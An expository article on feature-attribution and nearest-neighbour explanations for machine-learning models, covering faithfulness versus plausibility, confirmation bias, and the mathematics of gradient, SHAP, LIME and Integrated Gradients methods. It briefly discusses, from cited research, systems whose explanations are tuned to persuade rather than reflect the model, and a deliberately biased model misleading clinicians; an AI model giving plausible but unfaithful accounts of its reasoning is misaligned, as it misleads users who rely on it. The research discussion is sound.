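# Feature-attribution and nearest-neighbour explanations: when they reflect the model and when they reflect what the user expects

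## What a local explanation claims and how it can mislead

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer adjusts, during training, until the function gives mostly correct outputs on a large set of examples. An image classifier is a model that takes a photograph and returns a label for it. Suppose a classifier returns "hummingbird" for a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, and a separate program then draws a heatmap over the photograph with its brightest colours on the bird. The classifier may have recognised the bird, as most people would conclude from the heatmap. But it may instead have responded mainly to the feeder, and the heatmap program might have coloured in the bird whatever the classifier had responded to.

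The heatmap is a post-hoc explanation, because a separate procedure produces it after the model has been trained. It is also a local explanation, because it concerns one output for one input. Researchers call a heatmap over an image a saliency map. Saliency maps are a type of feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a blood-test value) a score for how much it mattered to the output. Another common type of local explanation, the nearest-neighbour explanation, shows the user a few stored examples that count as most similar to the input, such as other photographs of hummingbirds. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map, so a map for one photograph is weak evidence about how the classifier behaves in general.

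The feeder example is real. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, studied ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and compare image classifiers. They found a feeder in about 15% of its training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of a feeder in another 15%. They then collected photographs from the web that show a feeder but no hummingbird. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled these "hummingbird", including some that showed bees at the feeder, although bees have their own ImageNet label. The feeder is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the real task. Among the training photographs, this type of feeder appears only in those labelled "hummingbird", so a classifier's reliance on it need not lower its accuracy on an ordinary test. A good test score therefore doesn't show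 whether the classifier relies on the bird or the feeder. The team found 322 spurious features in 233 ImageNet classes.

Newer systems have the same weakness. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, on specially generated images and found that mainstream ones were susceptible, to varying degrees, to spurious correlations between objects. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that such models may still rely on the background when the object itself is missing.

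### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately reflects how the model behaves on a given input. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. Both definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, except that their definition of faithfulness refers to the model's "true reasoning process" rather than its behaviour. They also admit that the field has no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. Behaviour is easier to test. If a map marks the feeder, someone can remove the feeder from the photograph and see whether the label changes, although doing this properly is harder than it sounds.

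An explanation can have either property without the other, which gives four combinations. For the hummingbird photograph they look like this:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The classifier responds to the bird, and the map marks the bird. | The classifier responds to the feeder, and the map marks the feeder. |
| **Unfaithful** | The classifier responds to the feeder, and the map marks the bird. | The classifier responds to the bird, and the map marks a patch of empty sky. |

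A faithful but implausible map is often the most useful kind for a developer, because a bright feeder reveals a fault in the classifier. But it is easy to blame the map for that fault. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a recent review, lists heatmaps' tendency to highlight surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts as a weakness of the heatmaps. If the model did rely on the staples, though, the heatmap was faithful and the weakness is in the model.

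The unfaithful but plausible map is the hardest to notice because, as the table shows, a map that marks the bird looks the same whether the classifier used the bird or the feeder. The user can compare the map with what a person would look at to recognise a hummingbird, but that comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They object for a similar reason to scoring explanations against human annotations. A test that scores a heatmap by its overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the bird would also give the misleading map a high score.

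Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept or seek evidence that fits what one already believes, makes this problem worse. A person who expects a bird classifier to look for birds will glance at a highlighted bird and move on, whereas a highlighted feeder would give them a reason to stop. In *Why do explanations fail?*, a survey of the ways explanations go wrong, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) write that users may accept a misleading explanation without noticing the failure, and that a faithful explanation that contradicts their prior knowledge can lead them to doubt a correct prediction.

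An implausible explanation gives users a chance to notice a problem, but some miss it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even though they marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In one case, the highlighted areas lay outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

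### Where the concern came from

Lipton's 2016 paper divided interpretability into transparency, which means understanding how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which may offer useful information without revealing the mechanism. He worried that developers who tune explanations to satisfy the people who ask for them might, "deliberately or not", build a system that produces misleading but plausible explanations. He compared this to hiring and college admissions, where reporters and social scientists had found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. One of his technical examples is a game-playing program with a second model attached, which other researchers had trained to reproduce human players' explanations of their moves. That training rewards the second model for giving the reasons a person would give, but does not check those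 reasons against the program's actual choice.

Lipton thought post-hoc methods could be useful. For example, a diagnostic model might help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, much as doctors already cite case studies to support a treatment. But he asked anyone proposing such a method to state its purpose and show evidence that the method achieves it.

Four years later Jacovi and Goldberg found that many papers still ran the two properties together, or never named the one they were testing. Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. There, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". They also invented a system to show that usefulness does not establish faithfulness. It gives heatmaps over text. When the model's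 output is correct, the heatmap highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong it highlights random punctuation marks. Users learn to trust the outputs with the better-looking heatmaps, and their decisions improve. Yet every heatmap is unfaithful, since the highlighted words and marks had nothing to do with the output. (How a real system could know when it was wrong is beside the point; any correlation between nice-looking explanations and correct outputs would have some of the same effect.)

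*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up by the same pair, goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, arguing that persuasion is a goal of whoever gives the explanation and not part of the explanation's quality. But in the earlier paper they also criticised researchers who kept using single counterexamples to show that particular methods were unfaithful, since every explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

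In medicine, the argument centred on confirmation bias. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published the best-known version in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, under a title that called current explainable AI in health care a "false hope". According to *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022), they hold that explanations can be useful in aggregate but not for the individual patient. A clinician with one patient and one heatmap often cannot tell whether the explanation is sensible, and falls back on unsupported intuition. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports that Ghassemi and colleagues called this an "interpretability gap" and warned that people draw overconfident conclusions from explanations that may be unreliable, and come to trust that the model is accurate or fair.

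Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) give a clinical example of confirmation bias in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*. A doctor uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from scans, and several heatmaps highlight fat in the liver. The doctor recognises fatty liver, a known metabolic condition, and assumes that the model detects it too. However, the heatmaps only mark a region of the scan, which the doctor has interpreted as "fatty liver".

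In their 2022 reply to Ghassemi and her co-authors, Cinà, Röber and their colleagues accept this criticism for images. When a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model has picked up the kidney or something else in the same place. They argue that records with named entries are different, because a clinician who sees a patient's body-mass index and glucose level singled out knows what those are and can consider whether they make sense as reasons. They are right that the clinician can tell what the highlighted entries mean, but this doesn't show that the model used them. Clinicians would find body-mass index and glucose plausible anyway, so they might accept the explanation even if the model relied on something else.

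Oh answers that human experts also suffer from confirmation bias, and that nobody proposes to stop listening to them. This seems to me the weaker reply, because a shared bias doesn't make a given heatmap informative.

Oh's better point, near the end of the paper, is that researchers can inspect and test the inside of an AI system in ways they cannot with a human mind, so they can check its explanations.

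Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, respond to the harsher critics of these explanations, some of whom call them "fool's gold" that offers only "ersatz" understanding. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also had saliency maps. Such a gain matters to patients, but it is poor evidence of faithfulness because Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system would produce one too. Their stronger argument is that explanations can help users predict how a model's output will change when the input changes. An explanation that does this reflects the model's behaviour, so it is faithful to some degree in the sense defined above, even if it leaves out most of the computation.

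### When an explanation counts as evidence

An explanation is evidence about a model only if it would probably have looked different had the model worked differently. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Suppose the classifier uses either the bird or the background, feeder included, and that the user starts out giving each possibility 50%. The map then lights up the bird. The new probability that the classifier uses the bird is

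P(uses bird | bird lit) = P(bird lit | uses bird) × P(uses bird) ÷ P(bird lit)

where the vertical bar means "given that", and P(bird lit) adds up the chances of a lit bird under both possibilities.

If a user starts out 50% sure that a classifier uses the bird in a picture rather than the background, an insensitive method won't change that probability. It highlights the bird 90% of the time in either case, so a highlighted bird leaves the probability at 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.45), or 50%, and so does an unhighlighted one. A sensitive method highlights the bird 90% of the time when the classifier uses the bird and 30% of the time when it uses the background, so a highlighted bird raises the probability to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. It fails to highlight the bird 10% of the time in the first case and 70% of the time in the second, so an unhighlighted bird lowers the probability to 12.5%.

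A user who mistakes the insensitive method for the sensitive one goes from 50% to 75% sure for no reason. Looking at more maps can make the error worse. If the user treats each new photograph as independent evidence about the same classifier, each map that highlights the bird triples the odds, and after three photographs the user is about 96% sure when the correct figure is still 50%.

These percentages are only illustrative, but they show which number is missing in practice: how often the method highlights the bird when the classifier does not use it. A gallery of well-placed heatmaps from a good classifier suggests, at most, how often the method highlights the bird when the classifier does use it. Measuring the missing rate requires a classifier known to rely on the background. That rate may be high. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, concluded that explanations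 depend more on how much a feature stands out than on how much information it carries about the label, and a hummingbird in the middle of a photograph stands out whether or not the classifier uses it.

The 2023 paper on semantic match proposes that users write down a precise hypothesis in advance, for instance that when a road photograph contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, the crossing receives at least 80% of the total score. They then count how often the explanations match it. This stops users from remembering only the maps that fit, but it doesn't protect against an insensitive method, which might give the crossing its 80% anyway.

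The comparison also depends on which other model is used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that lacked a statistical correction found apparent brain responses. Similarly, several methods for explaining neural networks can return plausible explanations for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends comparing each finding with what the same method returns for a randomised network, and calls this a low bar. The bar is low in the hummingbird example because a method could always give different results for trained and random classifiers, yet still highlight the bird when a trained classifier relies on the feeder.

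## How feature-attribution scores are computed

A feature-attribution method takes a trained model f, an input x with d parts, called features, and one output number, usually the model's score for a single class. It returns one number for each feature. Some methods calculate these numbers by measuring how steeply the output changes around the input, and others by switching features off and running the model again. Whether a heatmap highlights the bird or the feeder in a photo depends partly on this calculation.

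Most models need a value for every feature, so switching a feature off means replacing its value. A pixel removed from a photograph, for example, still needs some colour. The replacement comes from the baseline (x′ in the formulas below), a reference input or distribution of inputs that represents the absence of a feature. For photographs, common baselines are a black image, a blurred copy and the average of the training images.

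### Scores from slopes

The simplest score is the gradient, which is the slope of the output as one feature changes and the others stay fixed:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at x

Software can compute all d slopes in one backward pass through a neural network, as it does during training. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for photographs that keeps only the largest absolute slope among a pixel's red, green and blue values, so its map can't show whether a pixel counts for or against the label.

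The gradient measures how fast the output would change if a feature changed by a tiny amount. If the gradient is large at the feeder's pixels, altering them slightly would change the hummingbird score, but painting out the whole feeder might not.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero, so it is exact for a linear model but can be badly wrong for a curved one. The method always uses a baseline of zero, whether or not the user chose it.

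Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. At each of these units, the method applies the following rule:

signal sent back = signal received, if that signal and the unit's input are both positive; otherwise 0

Guided backpropagation passes a gradient back through a ReLU only when both the unit's input and the gradient are positive, whereas the ordinary gradient requires only a positive input. The resulting score measures how much a slight increase in a feature would raise the output if we ignored every negative influence that reaches a ReLU. The method produces crisp maps, but Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that it can miss features that count against the label.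 In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its maps hardly changed even when they randomised the network's weights.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position in the photograph. For the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM gives each channel Aₖ a weight, adds up the weighted channels and discards negative totals:

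αₖ = average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions

map(position) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(position))

The map shows where the photograph contains patterns that, on average, raise the score for this class. It is coarse because *Grad-CAM* (2016) gives a grid of only 14 by 14 cells for two networks that were standard at the time, and software then stretches this grid over the photograph. A bright patch may therefore cover both a bird's beak and the feeder next to it. Averaging can also hide a pattern. If strengthening it on the bird raises the score by as much as strengthening it on the feeder lowers it, the channel's weight is zero and the pattern does not appear in the map. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying the channel's value at each position by the slope at that position.

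### Scores from switching features off

Occlusion replaces one feature, or a patch of neighbouring pixels, with its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to x′ᵢ)

Occlusion measures how much of the model's output is lost when a single feature, such as an image patch, is removed. It needs no access to the model's internals, but the model has to run again for every patch.

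SHAP goes further by switching off many combinations of features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Start with every feature absent, then add the features one at a time in a random order and note how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The feature's score is the average of that change over all possible orders:

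scoreᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only those features are present. The factor with the factorials is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is the average amount that feature i adds to the output when the features are added in random order.

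Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features. This is hard to estimate, so in practice their methods often treat the features as independent and fill in the absent ones from other records, which can pair a six-year-old's age with twenty years of employment. Estimating the expectation properly avoids such impossible combinations, but it can give a score to a feature the model never uses. Suppose a loan model uses income and ignores postcode. Postcode can still get a score, because it helps to predict income and so knowing it changes the expected output. That is a serious fault for someone who wants to know what the model relies on. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

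Calculating SHAP values exactly requires v(S) for all 2ᵈ sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm, gives exact values for models made of decision trees. For other models, programs sample some of the sets and estimate the rest.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the model near one input with a simpler model that a person can read. For a photograph, it divides the image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

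g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is on and 0 if it is off. The fit minimises

Σ_z π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) keeps the formula short, for instance by allowing only ten patches. The coefficients φᵢ are the scores. Each score is the amount that having that feature on adds to the output in the best linear summary of these altered copies.

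Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. But LIME's linear formula can only represent effects that depend on whether individual features are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain that model, because the tone belongs to the whole image.

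LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's fit gives exact Shapley values if it drops Ω and gives a copy with k features on the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) ÷ [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, which forces the formula to match the model exactly in those two cases. LIME's usual weights don't do this.

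### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients combines slopes with a baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

With a black baseline, the method fades the photograph in from black, measures how steeply the output changes with each pixel at every stage, and multiplies each pixel's average slope by its total change in brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. A feature's score is the part of the rise in output that belongs to it when all the features move from baseline to input together.

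The formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel's value and its baseline value, so a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, however much the model relies on it. If a classifier recognised a crow entirely by its black feathers, the map would still give those feathers a score of zero. With a white baseline, the crow's feathers could receive nonzero scores, but the white pixels of a swan would score zero.

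Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits on a black background, they used a black image. For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies its two input features to show how much the choice can matter. For the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5. With baseline (1, 0), only the second feature differs from the baseline, so it gets the full 1 and the first gets 0.

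Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output:

score₁ + … + score_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, because adding up all the slopes along a path gives the total rise between its ends. SHAP also satisfies completeness, because the changes in output as features are added, in any order, sum to the same total. Its baseline is the average output when no feature is known. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness grounds the meaning of a score's size and sign. If a model sets someone's insurance premium £300 above the baseline premium, the scores add up to £300. Raw gradients are rates of change, so they don't divide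 up a total in this way.

Both methods are also linear. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, f = a·f₁ + b·f₂, then each feature's score for f is a times its score for f₁ plus b times its score for f₂. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of an ensemble whose models vote with fixed weights, where each feature's score is the weighted sum of its scores for the separate models. Later proofs show that completeness and linearity together limit what the scores can reveal about a model.

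### One function, two answers

Suppose a fraud model looks for two warning signs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its output is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

so either sign at full strength is enough for the maximum score of 1. A transaction shows both signs, which makes the input (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The two signs play identical roles, so these calculations for x₁ apply equally to x₂:

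| Method | Calculation for x₁ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the output has already reached its cap, so the slope is 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second | 0.5 |
| SHAP | x₁ adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second | 0.5 |
| LIME, four on/off combinations with equal weight | average output with x₁ on, minus average output with x₁ off: 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |

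Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes this function to illustrate saturation, which they consider a failure of gradients and occlusion. Each input matters, but the output has stopped responding to it. Whether this is a failure depends on what the user wants to find out. A customer might ask whether the bank would have approved the payment without the first warning sign. It would not, because the second sign alone gives a fraud score of 1, so 0 is the right attribution for the first. A customer who saw an attribution of 0.5 might expect the fraud score to halve if the first sign were removed.

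An auditor might instead ask how much each sign contributed to raising the score from 0 to 1. Then 0.5 each is right, and the zeros would wrongly suggest that the model had not used either sign. The zeros also violate completeness, because they add up to 0 while the output rose by 1. All six calculations are correct, but if an explanation gives the numbers without the question, each reader may assume a different question.

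LIME can give either answer or anything between them, depending on how it weights the combinations. With equal weights, the distant combination (0, 0) counts as much as the transaction itself, and the fitted formula is 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, so each feature scores 0.5. This formula does not match the model exactly, since it gives 1.25 for the transaction and the model's output is 1. If switching off a feature divides a combination's weight by four, both scores fall to 0.2, and they approach 0 as the weight concentrates on the transaction.

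Integrated Gradients and SHAP can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes the full output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller value along the path from baseline to input. SHAP gives each feature 0.5, because changing either one alone from its baseline value leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

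Guided Backpropagation has a problem that a better-chosen question won't fix. A network can compute the fraud score as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and the method then gives both features 0, because the signal reaching the ReLU is negative and the method discards it. Another network can compute it as x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The direct route now gives each feature 1, and the method discards the negative signal that should have cancelled it. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, yet the scores are 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Scores that differ between models with identical behaviour can't be a reliable guide to behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance. (Grad-CAM gives no score here, as the function has no convolutional layer.)

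### How local the scores are

All these methods explain one output for one input, but several of them run the model on inputs that look nothing like it. The 0.5 for each warning sign depends on the model's output for a transaction with no warning signs. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) examined how much LIME and SHAP rely on such dissimilar inputs. They built a model whose output is 2x₂² when x₁ is above zero and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ fixed at 2, the output is 8 when x₁ is above zero and −4 otherwise, so changing x₁ affects the output only if it crosses that boundary.

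The researchers expected a local explanation to give x₁ a large score close to the boundary, where a small change could flip the output, and a smaller score further away. But LIME and SHAP gave it a constant score on each side of the boundary. SHAP's baseline in this experiment was a bell curve centred on zero, and working through the formula gives x₁ a score of 3.75 whether its value is 0.01 or 2. That score is a sound comparison with the population as a whole, but a user who took it to mean that a slight change in x₁ would alter the output would be right at 0.01 and wrong at 2.

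The model's behaviour on distant cases affects SHAP and LIME scores in different ways. SHAP fills in absent features from the whole population, so a patient's score partly reflects how the model treats very different patients. LIME's version for tables also draws replacements from the whole population. Its weights are meant to favour nearby cases, but they depend only on how many features have changed, so replacing a 40-year-old's age with 41 counts the same as replacing it with 90.

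Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference cases close to the input. On their test model, the score for x₁ shrank as x₁ moved away from the boundary. The local comparison can also reverse a score's sign. For example, a loan applicant may have a higher predicted risk than the average applicant but a lower one than anyone with similar finances, so the applicant's features appear to raise or lower the risk depending on the reference group.

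A smaller neighbourhood is not always better, however. As it shrinks to nothing, every score goes to zero, because the input is compared with itself. Someone has to choose the size, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the scores for a range of sizes. They also tried fitting a straight line very close to the input. When x₁ was just below zero, the line straddled the boundary and gave x₂ a positive score, although x₂ was lowering the output.

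### The present range of methods and what to report

Most newer methods modify one of those above. Expected Gradients, for example, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines taken from the data. Guided Integrated Gradients chooses a path that avoids regions where the slopes are uninformative, and Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred photograph and sharpens it. RISE averages the outputs for thousands of randomly masked copies of the input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the output back through the network, with each layer dividing up the total it receives. Sarpong and Commey, whose literature search ran to the end of 2024 with one later addition, sort the newer methods by the choices a user has to make.

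Sarpong and Commey argue that none of these methods is free of assumptions, and that two methods disagreeing about an output reveals something about the model only if they share the same assumptions. They propose that any study using attributions should state ten things:

1. the model and the exact output number under explanation
2. what counts as a feature, and any smoothing or rescaling of the map
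3. the baseline
4. what the method puts in place of absent features
5. the path or the sampling scheme
6. which properties, such as completeness, the method has
7. the number of samples or steps, with random seeds and the likely error
8. whether the scores change when someone randomises the model or its training labels
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply to this case

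Sarpong and Commey's sample entry for an image classifier is a short paragraph that specifies, among other things, a baseline blurred over 30 pixels and a path of 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with a path of 2,000 steps. In their entry for a credit model, they warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the scores understate the two variables' joint effect. The first seven items on the checklist let another researcher reproduce the numbers and see what they measure. Only the eighth and ninth test whether the scores reflect the model, and a fully documented attribution could still do badly on both. The checklist is a proposal, and Sarpong and Commey say the field has not adopted it as a standard.

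### Language models

Researchers now apply many of the same methods to language models, where the features are usually tokens (words or pieces of words). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists three common ways to score tokens: Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, and attention, which uses the model's own weights for combining information from different tokens. Extensions of these methods score pairs of tokens or whole phrases, since a word like "not" means little without the words around it. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SHAP can be too slow for large-scale use on long texts, whereas gradient methods are easy to run with standard software.

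Occlusion is easy to apply to language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compared it, on six models, with gradients and with ReAgent, which replaces a token with plausible alternatives instead of masking it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) includes a version that replaces a whole sentence with end-of-sequence markers and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes.

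*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes TokenSHAP, a variant of SHAP that measures how similar the model's response remains when a token is missing. A token can therefore get a high score because removing it changes the wording of the answer, even if the answer stays just as correct.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that researchers developed feature-attribution methods for tables and images and have not adapted them well to language models. Sarpong and Commey also call attribution for large language models an open problem. A classifier produces one score to explain, but a chatbot writes hundreds of tokens and may write different ones next time, so the user has to decide which output the attribution scores should explain.

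Choosing a baseline is also harder. The 2025 study of attribution graphs runs Integrated Gradients in 20 steps from the end-of-sequence marker to the actual text, using the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The points in between blend the marker with a word. They don't match any text that anyone could type, but the scores depend on how the model responds to them.

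## How nearest-neighbour explanations are chosen

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the user whole stored cases, usually from the model's training data. A program scores every stored case against the input using a relevance metric, a formula for how similar or relevant each case is, and shows the case with the highest score or the top few. This method needs no baseline because it doesn't switch off parts of the input.

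Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compared 14 relevance metrics, some of which don't use the model at all. The idea of using the model goes back to Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, who used a trained neural network or decision tree to measure how similar two cases were. They thought this method would suit medicine.

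### The main relevance metrics

Call the input x and a stored case s. The simplest metric compares the raw inputs:

R(x, s) = −‖x − s‖²

The similarity score is the negative of the squared straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, so closer cases score higher. For photographs, it compares colours pixel by pixel.

According to Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Caruana and colleagues measured the same distance inside the network, between the representations h(x) and h(s) at its last hidden layer:

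R(x, s) = −‖h(x) − h(s)‖²

Many programs replace the distance with the cosine:

cos(u, v) = u · v ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine compares directions and ignores lengths. The lists (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine of 1, the maximum, although they are far apart.

A third type of metric uses the training loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits a label. Let g(x) be the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's own settings, using the predicted label for x, and let g(s) be the same for a stored case with its recorded label. (The gradients in the previous section were slopes with respect to the input's features.) The metric is

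R(x, s) = cos(g(x), g(s))

Two cases score highly if training on either one would push the model's settings in nearly the same direction.

Influence functions estimate how the loss on x would change if s had counted for more or less during training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give the formula

influence of s on x = −g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(s)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Giving s a little more weight shifts the settings in the direction −H⁻¹g(s), and multiplying by g(x) converts that shift into a change in the loss on x. A negative result means that s helped. Removing s from n training cases amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the loss on x should change by about g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(s) ÷ n. Hanawa and colleagues drop the minus sign so that helpful cases come out on top.

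Koh and Liang worked through the formula for logistic regression, a simple model that weights the features and adds them up. They trained one to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7. Multiplying the raw images together cannot reveal this, because pixel values are never negative and so every image with the same label appears to help.

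The same algebra shows a weakness of the gradient cosine in logistic regression. There, g(s) is the raw input multiplied by a number, and only the number's sign affects the cosine. The metric is therefore cos(x, s) when the labels match and −cos(x, s) when they differ. The model's weights affect the result only through the predicted label, so a feature with a weight of zero still counts towards similarity. In a deep network, the gradients also depend on the internal representations, so the weights don't cancel in this way.

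Influence functions can rank the same few outliers near the top for many different inputs, because cases that the model fits badly have large gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, add that the top few cases often repeat one another. They scored small sets of training examples by how well a combination of the examples' gradients could reconstruct the gradient of the output being explained. Common ways of choosing the set, such as taking the most influential examples, often did worse than choosing at random. Their alternative picks a few of the 100 most influential examples to represent the rest of the 100.

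### Three things a neighbour might show

A person who sees a neighbour may conclude that it looks like the input, that the model treats it like the input, or that it helped cause the output. These are separate claims. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes how easily a user moves beyond the first, from noticing similar attributes to expecting a similar prediction or even a similar true value.

Raw-input distance supports only the claim of resemblance, because the model does not enter the calculation. Swapping the model for a completely different one would leave the neighbours unchanged. Take a model that answers 1 when feature b exceeds 0.5 and ignores feature a. The input is (10, 0.6), so the model answers 1, and there are two stored cases:

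| Stored case (a, b) | Distance using a and b | Distance using b alone | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B = (2, 0.7) | 8.0 | 0.1 | 1 |

A is nearest by raw distance, but the model classifies it differently. B is nearest if we measure distance in b alone. Putting the features on a common scale doesn't solve the problem. If we divide a by 10, A is still nearer, at a distance of 0.2 compared with 0.81 for B.

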